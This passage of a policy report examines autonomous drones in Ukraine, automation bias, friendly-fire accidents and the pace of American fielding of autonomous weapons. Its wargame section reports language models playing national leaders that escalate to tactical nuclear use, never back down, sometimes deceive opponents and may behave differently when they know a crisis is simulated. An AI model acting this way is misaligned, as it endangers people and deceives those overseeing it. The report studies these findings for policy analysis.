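|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 30–60 | 22 |
| 20% | 5 | 15–30 | 11 |
| 50% (the best pilots) | 2 | 6–12 | 4 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 4–9 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 4–8 | 2 |

The last column assumes that each drone succeeds or fails independently. One good jammer may stop every piloted drone sent at the same target, so the real numbers without terminal guidance could be higher. CSIS reports that units with the software often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This fits the table, but the same interviewees may have supplied both sets of figures.

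Raising the hit rate from 20% to 70% cuts the crew effort for each hit by more than two-thirds, even if crews stay the same size and their commanders still approve every attack. Training also becomes much shorter, since soldiers can learn the automatic functions in a day or less. These savings weaken the argument that a shortage of people requires weapons that choose their own targets.

Terminal guidance would be worth buying even if the estimate were far too high. If a drone costs $500, for example, a $100 module raises its price by a fifth and pays for itself once the hit rate also rises by a fifth, from 20% to 24%. Russia seems to have reached the same conclusion, because every Molniya model in mass production now has basic guidance of this kind.

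### The V2U and the evidence for full autonomy

The V2U is a propeller-driven Russian loitering munition with a warhead of about 3 kg. Its electric version can fly an estimated 40 to 60 km. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), Ukraine's military intelligence service first spotted it at a public military event in Kazan, Russia, in September 2024. Russia first used it in combat in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. By mid-May, Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day, partly to train the drone's software.

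That count comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert known as "Flash" who examines wrecked drones and has since become an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister. Most public knowledge about the V2U comes from him and the intelligence service. Both have an interest in alarming Ukraine's allies, who could tighten controls on the Western parts in the drone, but they have also published photographs of those parts.

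The V2U appears to navigate without satellites by comparing what its camera sees with images stored on board. A laser sensor measures its height above the ground. Its computer is a commercial module from the American company Nvidia and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a published program that finds objects in pictures. Ukrainian intelligence believes the drone uses this equipment to search for and select targets. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says that recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers is feasible, but that the overall claim needs qualifying.

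The best evidence of full autonomy is that some V2U drones had no modem through which a pilot could have steered them. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems. That September, Beskrestnov told the Ukrainian site Mezha that at least three wrecks had none, and CSIS found the same in those from October and November. Nobody can steer or stop a drone that has no receiver. Such a drone might still fly to a place its crew chose before launch, so the missing modem does not prove that the software selected the target. But a crew attacking a known location would have little use for a program that recognises vehicles. CSIS's conclusion that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone in combat is therefore reasonable.

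Later finds complicate this account. In early 2026, Beskrestnov reported a V2U with a Chinese modem that can relay signals from drone to drone, according to Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency*. Russia may be producing versions with and without a link, or its crews may have wanted some control back. The Molniya, by contrast, seems to have become more autonomous. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports that Ukraine recovered one carrying only a camera and a computer, an arrangement previously seen only on the V2U. If Russia lets a drone it launches by the thousand select its own targets, full autonomy could quickly become common.

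The evidence that V2Us fight as a swarm is weaker. Groups of up to seven have flown together with differently coloured wings, and CSIS infers that they recognise one another by sight, though it cannot confirm this. It is hard to tell from video what the software did. The Lancet's maker credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had probably steered the final approach.

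No reliable public data show how often the V2U hits a military target or how it compares with a piloted drone. Russia has learned something from each launch, as advocates of early fielding would expect, but nobody outside Russia can tell how much.

### Errors and harm to civilians

In May 2025, seven V2U drones attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. According to Beskrestnov, the drones detected vehicles near a parcel office and people at a nearby market, formed a circle and then dived at them. CSIS treats the attack as evidence that the drones left their planned mission and chose the targets themselves.

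Long War Journal offers two possible explanations, if that is what happened. The software may have been unable to distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones, or its programmers may have set it to treat civilian vehicles as targets, because soldiers on both sides use them. More testing would help with the first problem but not the second, which would be a human decision that better software would only carry out more efficiently.

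A third possibility is that a pilot directed the attack. V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so the drones at Velykyi Burluk may have had them too. The attack is the best-known case in this war of an autonomous weapon attacking civilians, but it may not have been autonomous. Russia is unlikely to publish records that could show what happened, and a drone destroys much of the evidence when it explodes.

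Human control has not kept civilians safe either. In the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction*, Beskrestnov cites an unnamed medical facility near Pokrovsk, where FPV attacks along roads caused 70% of injuries. The figure combines soldiers and civilians, so the civilian share can't be worked out from it. Without separate counts for piloted and autonomous drones, nobody can say which harm civilians more often.

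### Faster decisions with people still involved

Software that connects people has had a clearer effect on decision speed than autonomous weapons have. In Russia's Glaz/Groza system, for example, a drone pilot using Glaz places a crosshair on a target and marks it with one click. Glaz works out the coordinates and sends them to a colleague's tablet, where Groza calculates how to aim the gun. An officer passes the instructions to the gun crew. When the first shell lands, the pilot marks the impact and Groza corrects the aim. CSIS reports that the system cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes, with people involved at every stage.

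Ukraine's Delta system provides several decision-support functions. Its Mission Control tool lets units plan drone flights and avoid hitting their own side. Another tool, Vezha, shares live drone video. An AI program called Avengers helps staff find targets in the video, which staff can then send to units able to strike them.

In early 2025, Russian military scholars estimated that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine's in this kind of software. Russia's defence minister announced Svod that August, with trials due in the autumn. According to NATO C2COE's *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration*, Svod combines reconnaissance feeds, maps and unit status reports. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called “Svod”* (2026), citing Forbes, reported in January that Russia was preparing to deploy it to compensate for rigid command and slow decisions.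 As in China, faster software will help little if officers must still wait for permission to act.

Drones now carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to Bondar and Mande of CSIS. A deputy head of Russia's drone forces gave a similar figure for Russia, "up to" 80% of fire missions, and said Russian forces hit about 300 targets a day. He has a reason to stress the importance of drones, and a count of missions doesn't measure the damage they did. Neither 80% figure shows how many of the missions used autonomy. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year.

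### Cables, pilots and countermeasures

Both armies found a way around jamming that needs no autonomy. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, which carries the video and the pilot's commands as light. Radio jamming can't affect this link, and the pilot keeps control until impact. Russia began using these drones to serious effect in mid-2024. By June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side had deployed AI drones at scale, and that both had turned to fibre-optic ones because machine vision was not ready. Ukraine led in command software but was rushing to catch up with Russia's production of fibre-optic drones, a much simpler technology.

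The cable's weight reduces the amount of explosive a drone can carry and shortens its flight, whereas the Molniya's guidance software adds almost no weight. Terminal guidance is therefore likely to be better over long distances, while a cable is likely to be better where range matters less and a person needs to choose exactly what to hit.

Better radios also help pilots keep control. Some Molniyas now send video through powerful transmitters and directional antennas, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s prominent drone expert “Flash”* (2026). Shahed long-range attack drones can pass signals to one another, so the link continues through the rest if Ukraine shoots one down. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Real-Time Guided Drones Destroy Home of Ukrainian EW Expert Flash* reports that an operator in Russia used such a network to strike the house near Kyiv of Beskrestnov, the expert known as Flash.

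Pilots remain necessary for most attacks. The Ukrainian report *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (UNN, September 2026) concluded that AI helps drones navigate and recognise targets under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator. The software is improving, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

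The enemy soon adapts to whatever a new drone can do. Militarnyi's *‘Dronefall’ has reached the latest Russian V2U drones* reported in about June 2025 that a Ukrainian project to shoot down drones with other drones had begun bringing down V2Us, about four months after their first combat use. Jamming cannot stop a V2U with no radio link, but an interceptor can still ram it. According to Beskrestnov, Russia was already training the V2U to dodge interceptors. As more drones steer themselves, defenders are also looking at decoys, a subject of LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). Decoys fool a drone's recognition software rather than jam its radio link, so the side with better-tested software should waste fewer drones.

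Companies that ignore this cycle fall behind. The American drone maker Skydio built its X2 to requirements the Pentagon set in the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming in Iraq and Afghanistan. The drone used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming made it unreliable in 2022. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine over the next two years while developing a replacement that copes with jamming. This is good evidence for getting equipment to users early. It also supports realistic testing, since a trial against a competent jammer would have exposed the fault before the war.

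Neither side has used autonomy to break the deadlock. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line. This has probably helped an outnumbered army avoid defeat. Conventional drone attacks have also had serious effects. In July 2025, Russian drones were hitting two or three Ukrainian vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, and troops had to carry supplies in on foot. The Institute for the Study of War's account of those attacks does not require any drone to have chosen its own targets.

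### What may not carry over to a war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would take place largely at sea and over much greater distances than the war in Ukraine. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, more than twice the range of an electric V2U. A 3 kg warhead can destroy a truck but would do little damage to a large warship. Bigger drones could fly further and carry more, but they cost more. A force can afford to lose nine $500 drones for every hit, but not nine that cost $1 million each. Cheap FPV drones would matter most if Chinese troops landed and fought near the beaches or in cities.

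Autonomy may be more valuable at sea than in Ukraine because remote control would be harder to maintain. A fibre-optic cable could not cover such distances, and an enemy would try to cut satellite links. But a drone that navigates by comparing the ground with stored pictures could not do so over open water. Although a ship is easy to see against the sea, the software would have to tell warships from merchant vessels in busy shipping lanes. Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with remotely piloted boats, but CSIS's study of Ukraine listed autonomy on and under the sea among the main challenges Ukrainian developers had yet to solve.

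The length of the war could matter even more. Russia and Ukraine have improved their drones over several years, with workshops close to the front and supplies arriving by land. A war over Taiwan might last only weeks, and a blockade could stop new models from reaching the island. If countermeasures take four months to arrive, as they did with the V2U, a new weapon might keep its advantage for the entire war, which is a good reason to have it ready at the start. But its users might have no time to correct a serious fault, so they would need to find it in peacetime.

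## Accidents, human supervision and escalation at machine speed

The US Army had 19 years to find Patriot's faults before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and testers found some of them. Patriot batteries still shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion, killing three people. Human crews were supervising the batteries both times, so the cases show that supervision does not always prevent a weapon's mistake from killing people.

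### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The jet also did not answer Patriot's coded "friend or foe" signal, probably because its transponder had lost power without alerting the two airmen.

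The battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They could not check it against a wider picture of the airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

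Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before firing. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this safeguard failed. On 2 April, he writes, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion's command post told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

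The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported a different account from US Central Command, which found that two batteries and the command post had each mistaken the jet for a missile, and that the command post ordered the launch. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The accounts disagree about whether anyone intended to fire. In both, people had more than one chance to stop the attack but lacked good enough information to do so.

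The inquiries also differed on blame. Central Command attributed the Tornado's loss to its transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the computer's criteria, the crew's training and the rules for opening fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, criticised the identification equipment, the largely automatic operation and the poor data sharing between air-defence systems.

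Patriot did its main job well. The board found that batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and definitely stopped eight. But Patriot also shot down two coalition aircraft by mistake. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. The two mistakes therefore amount to one per 20,500 sorties, but 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements. When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy targets, friends can make up a large share of what a weapon hits even if it rarely mistakes them for enemies. Testers therefore need to know how many friendly aircraft and enemy targets the weapon will meet, as well as how accurate its software is.

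The Army found that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked but did not correct the fault, although advocates of early fielding expect a force to find faults through use and correct them. Operational tests had revealed the misclassification, and crews had reported close calls in the 1991 Gulf War. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that these warnings did not reach operator training. Hawley had described the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the 1991 war, the Army also reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews.

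After the second accident, the coalition also lost the use of the weapon, because the Air Force barred the batteries from firing even in self-defence. They launched nothing more in that campaign, and fortunately no more Iraqi missiles came.

American forces have made a similar mistake since. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a friendly F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The Navy blamed misidentification under pressure, along with degraded communications and identification equipment. Defense-Aerospace's account of the investigation, *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, puts the ship's identification failures at an average of 11 a day.

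### USS *Vincennes* and the misreading of correct data

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from a nearby Iranian airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The Navy's own inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but left the crew to work out what it was. This is less clear-cut than the correct identification that Kahn and colleagues describe. The crew reported a fighter descending towards them. Fogarty thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led them to distort the data unconsciously.

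The crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a computer's wrong conclusion, while the *Vincennes* crew misread correct data. Telling operators to be more sceptical of machines might therefore have saved the Tornado, but not the airliner. Both crews believed they were under attack and had only minutes or seconds to act. A better remedy would address that pressure, for instance by showing clearly whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. The large displays on the *Vincennes* did not show this clearly.

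### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published as a journal article in 2024) tested for both among about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

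In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI program, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was right.

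People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They were more likely to do so when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, and less likely if they had done well when practising. Horowitz and Kahn also combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one score, and estimated how often people would change an answer on an AI's advice. The estimate was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those with somewhat higher scores and 16% for those with the highest. People seem to become overconfident in AI after a little experience and more careful after a lot. A short introductory course could therefore make operators worse at supervising a weapon.

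These percentages count every change of answer, including sensible ones, so they do not measure automation bias directly. The later study of West Point cadets measures it more directly. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and comparable members of the public in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

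This suggests that training helps, although the cadets may have differed from the public in other ways. They also did the task three years later and were much better at it in practice. Neither group risked anything by being wrong or worked for months with a machine that was nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. As targeting software improves, its users may therefore become less likely to notice its remaining mistakes.

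### When approval becomes a formality

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran, with help from the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. That averages one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about one every 200 seconds over the month.

Those intervals do not show how long anyone spent on a target, because several people can work at once and planners can prepare targets long before a war. The table shows how much time officers would have for each target if they checked every one on the day of the strike, each working a 12-hour shift without a break.

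| Targets per day | One officer checks all | 10 officers share the work | 50 officers share the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 minutes | 72 minutes | 6 hours |
| 433 (the month's average) | 100 seconds | 17 minutes | 83 minutes |
| 1,000 (the first day) | 43 seconds | 7 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 10,000 | 4 seconds | 43 seconds | 4 minutes |

If a careful check takes ten minutes, 1,000 targets a day require 14 officers, which any large headquarters could provide. A shortage of time to check planned strikes is therefore mostly the result of staffing decisions. More staff would not have given the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado more time, because the missile they thought they saw would have arrived within about a minute.

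AI may lead militaries to cut the staff who could check its targets. Kahn and colleagues report that an Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. Keeping 50 of those people to check targets would preserve almost all of the reduction in staff. But commanders may prefer to use any spare capacity to strike more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

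The usual example of rushed approval is Israel's Lavender program, where one officer reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target. Kahn and colleagues now think early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, giving officers more time would have changed little, because the commanders had already decided how many mistakes to tolerate.

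Extra time also helps little without independent information. The Patriot crew had little information beyond a missile symbol on their screen, and studying it longer could not have shown them that it was wrong. A supervisor needs a second source, such as another sensor or a recent photograph, and must be able to refuse without being punished. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect "fully automated". He is no longer sure what adequate training would be, because people are very poor at watching a machine for hours and then intervening correctly within seconds.

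A force can measure how well its officers catch targeting errors before approving attacks. During exercises, it could add known false targets to the queue and count how many the officers reject, much as airports test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into baggage scans. Suppose the software is wrong about 10 of every 1,000 targets. Officers who catch 80% of the errors would let two mistaken attacks through, while officers who catch 10% would let nine through. Both groups would satisfy a rule that merely requires a human in the loop.

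### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an air strike hit the site of a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed many children. Ukrainian news site Focus (2026) puts the toll at at least 123 children, while the headline of a Greek report gives 168 schoolgirls. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

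The investigators' findings are known only through leaks. Focus names Bloomberg as the source of the fullest account, and Chinese state television (2026) summarised American reporting of it in September. Unnamed officials said the site had once been a military facility, but that commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst reportedly noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not linked to the main targeting database. According to Sgourdou (2026) in HuffPost Greece, CNN had reported in July that military personnel ignored warnings about old entries in the database.

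The officials also blamed over-reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. By late September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

If the leaks are accurate, this was a form of automation bias that neither experiment tested. Participants in the experiments could err by following bad advice, but not by failing to act when a machine gave no warning. The leaks do not show that Maven proposed the school as a target, or suggest that a weapon chose it. The case is therefore evidence about decision-support systems, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover. A requirement to look at a recent picture before each strike might have prevented the error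 and would have added a few minutes per target.

### Wargames and simulated leaders

An accident is far more dangerous if it starts or widens a war. Most evidence on this risk comes from wargames, because no two countries have yet fought a war mainly with weapons that choose their own targets.

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame set in a future in which the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea all have AI and autonomous forces. The people playing the governments changed how much autonomy their machines had in order to signal resolve, and the machines' speed led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

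This was one exploratory game, so it shows how such escalation could happen but not how likely it is. The weapons did not exist, so the organisers had to assume how they would behave.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight fictional countries for 14 turns, with a single model controlling all eight in each game. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The GPT-4 version without safety training was the most erratic. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly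 of historical interest.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used much stronger models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash took the roles of rival nuclear powers in 21 games against one another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, even when losing. The models reasoned about their opponent's beliefs and sometimes tried to deceive it. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline but much more aggressive in games with one.

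The change from 2024 to 2026 suggests that greater intelligence does not by itself make a model more peaceful. Payne's models seemed to escalate as a way to win, whereas the earlier models often gave poor reasons or none. The deadline effect also matters because a military adviser might well tell a model that time is running out.

These games do not show what an autonomous drone would do. The models played presidents choosing from a written list of options that ran up to nuclear war, whereas a drone's software detects vehicles in camera images and has no such options. The games are more relevant to a headquarters that asks a language model for advice in a crisis, but even there a model may behave differently when its input indicates that the crisis is invented. Payne also did not have people play the same 21 games, so his results cannot show that people would have been more careful.

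### The comparison with stock-market crashes

Scharre and others have warned of a "flash war", in which autonomous forces react to each other so quickly that fighting spreads before anyone can stop it. The name comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

US regulators traced the crash to one large automated sale of futures contracts at a time when investors were already nervous. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and sold them on to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Each program followed its own rules, but together they drove the price down. The exchange's computer then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

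Two patrols of armed drones could interact in a similar way. Suppose one side programs its drones to follow any intruder closely, and the other programs its drones to jam anything within five kilometres. If the first side's drones treat jamming as the start of an attack, they will fire, and the second side's will fire back. Each rule might seem sensible to the people who wrote it, but neither side could test how the rules interact, because it doesn't know the other's.

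The comparison with automated trading exaggerates how fast fighting could spread. Every trading program receives the same price almost instantly and can trade thousands of times a minute. Drones must detect each other, fly and aim, and they run out of ammunition. A missile travelling at 900 km/h takes almost seven minutes to cover 100 km. A fight between two patrols could be over in seconds, but it would take long enough to spread across a region that people could intervene, unless their forces had standing orders to join in.

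Governments can also decline to treat an accident as a reason for war. After 290 people died on the airliner in 1988, Iran did not widen the conflict, and about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq.

The comparison is too reassuring in another respect. After the crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can undo a missile strike. There is also no authority that can halt both armies as an exchange can halt trading. Each side can still build a pause into its own forces, for example by ordering drones to withdraw after the first shots and wait for instructions. It would risk losing some drones but would not need the other side's agreement.

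### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

Defenders of autonomy can reply that frightened people are a poor safeguard. The Aegis system on the USS Vincennes had the right data in 1988 when the crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655, and a simple rule against firing at a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code would have saved everyone on the airliner. Software doesn't panic or misread data to fit its expectations. If it made fewer mistakes than crews in the same situations, requiring human approval could lead to more deaths.

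Nobody has published the figures needed to compare how often human crews and software make mistakes. A fair test would give them the same difficult cases, including broken transponders, civilian aircraft and false radar tracks, and count both mistaken attacks and missed enemies. Patriot's record in 2003 cannot replace such a test, because nobody knows how many friendly aircraft a fully manual system would have hit or how many missiles it would have failed to intercept.

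The risk of escalation also depends on whether mistakes happen at the same time, not just on their average number. If the crews of 100 ships each had a 1% chance of a mistaken attack on any day, independently of one another, they would average one such attack a day. If software on all 100 ships erred on only 0.2% of days, but made the same error everywhere at once, it would average one attack every five days. However, those attacks would come 100 at a time, about once every 500 days. A government can explain one mistaken attack as an accident, but would find it far harder to explain 100 on the same day. Real errors would fall between these extremes, and a force could reduce the danger by using different software on different ships.

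Another possible advantage of autonomy is that a machine has no life to defend. The crews that shot down the Tornado and the airliner fired because they thought they were about to be hit. An uncrewed launcher or ship could wait for better evidence, even at the risk of being destroyed. Its owner could also respond more calmly to losing it. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

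To get this benefit, a force would have to program its machines to hold fire when in doubt, but commanders may refuse if the machines are expensive or protect people nearby. Rivals may also be more willing to shoot at a machine with nobody on board. Wong and colleagues similarly concluded from the RAND game that crewed forces may deter an attack better than uncrewed ones.

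## Whether American military strengths can make up for slower fielding

A force that fields autonomous weapons later than its rival can still win if its people fight well enough to make up for the delay. Defenders of a human-centred doctrine expect American forces to do this and usually cite six strengths: mission command, experienced sergeants, joint operations, demanding exercises, combat experience and allies. No force with these strengths has fought a war against an autonomy-first force. American forces used AI heavily against Iran in 2026, but Iran was a much weaker enemy. The rest of the evidence comes by analogy from older wars, exercises and wargames.

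### What each strength could offset

A platoon trained in mission command can keep pursuing its commander's aim after it loses contact with headquarters, which partly makes up for a lack of machines that can do the same. Autonomy makes this training more useful, because officers used to stating an aim and its limits have some practice for instructing machines. But Petraeus and Flanagan warn in *The Autonomous Battlefield* that software needs far more explicit instructions than a trusted captain, and that American military schools do not yet systematically teach officers to give them. Better software can also undermine mission command, because a general who can watch every platoon may start directing them all. Bondar and Mande of CSIS credit Delta's success to a focus on soldiers' needs rather than on helping commanders micromanage.

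Experienced sergeants lead small teams, train new soldiers and notice when equipment malfunctions. They could help a force that is late to field autonomous systems use the few it has well, but autonomy removes most of an expert's advantage in steering drones. In Ukraine, drones with guidance software reportedly hit more often than the best pilots do without it, and soldiers can learn to use it in a day. Experts would still be better at choosing a launch site, keeping the drones working and recognising when to distrust the software.

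In joint operations, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines fight as one force. This can make a small stock of weapons more effective. For instance, if an Army drone finds a ship and the Navy has the nearest suitable munition, the Navy can strike it. Autonomy makes this cooperation more valuable because software could match thousands of sensors and weapons, but only if the services' systems can exchange data.

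Demanding exercises are the closest substitute for combat. A force with only a few prototypes can give them to units that train against a skilled opponent, and learn how to use the machines and how they fail. This training is more valuable for weapons that do more without supervision. But exercises are easy to cut. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing on the Army's budget, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of the Department of the Army* (2026), Senator Jack Reed put the service's readiness shortfall at nearly $2 billion and mentioned reports that training rotations might be cancelled and flight hours cut.

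American officers also have far more combat experience than Chinese ones. On one day of the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition flew 2,570 attack sorties. *Wargaming a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) reports that China's air units averaged one flight every five days in the 1979 war with Vietnam. This experience is worth less where autonomy changes how forces fight. Many Russian units, but few American ones, have operated for months under constant drone attack and jamming. Experienced people can also leave or lose their jobs. Reed, a Democrat, told the same hearing that the Pentagon had fired more than two dozen generals and admirals in a year without cause.

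Allies can offset a shortage of long-range weapons by providing bases close to the fighting, where cheaper, shorter-range drones are useful. They can also share what they have learned, as Ukraine does. Autonomy makes both contributions more valuable, because a force that fields it late needs nearby launch sites and others' combat data. But each ally will decide for itself whether to take part in a war.

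### How large the edge must be

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed two models of how numbers and quality trade off in battle. Suppose one force has *A* units, each of which destroys enemy units at a rate *a*, and the other has *B* units with a rate *b*. Under his square law, which applies when every unit can aim at any enemy unit, the forces are evenly matched when *aA*² = *bB*². Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A force with half as many units therefore needs each unit to be four times as effective.

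The linear law describes one-on-one duels or unaimed fire into an area the enemy occupies. A larger force cannot concentrate its fire in these conditions, so its strength is proportional to its numbers, and the forces are evenly matched when *aA* = *bB*. A force with half as many units then needs only twice the effectiveness per unit to match its opponent.

These laws can give a rough idea of how much a delay matters. Suppose a rival's fleet of autonomous drones doubles every year, and the United States expands its own at the same rate but starts later. Petraeus and Flanagan report a similar pace for Ukraine, which assembled about 3.5 million drones in 2025 and could assemble seven million in 2026. The table shows how much more effective each American drone would have to be to make the fleets evenly matched.

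| American delay | American fleet as a share of the rival's | Edge needed under the square law | Edge needed under the linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 84% | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 71% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 2 years | 25% | 16 times | 4 times |
| 3 years | 12.5% | 64 times | 8 times |

Doubling the delay squares the edge that the late force needs. In one variant of their Taiwan wargame, Cancian and colleagues made American pilots 30% more lethal than Chinese ones. That edge would make up for a delay of just over two months under the square law and four and a half months under the linear law. Terminal guidance that raised the hit rate from 20% to 70% would make up for about 11 months under the square law and 22 under the linear law, but only against a rival without such guidance, and Russia already has it.

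Both laws assume that all the units on a side are alike and keep fighting at a constant rate until the enemy destroys them. They also assume that no unit hides, retreats or runs out of ammunition, and that neither side receives reinforcements. The square law also assumes that each unit can see and reach every enemy unit, and that it switches to a new target as soon as it destroys its current one.

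Drone combat may fit neither law. An attack drone destroys itself when it strikes, so a fleet shrinks even if nobody shoots at it. Most attack drones hit vehicles, soldiers and antennas rather than other drones, so two fleets can both do great damage without reducing each other. One jammer can stop many drones at once. A force can also launch only as many drones as its crews can prepare. Interceptor drones that ram attackers one at a time probably come closest to the linear law.

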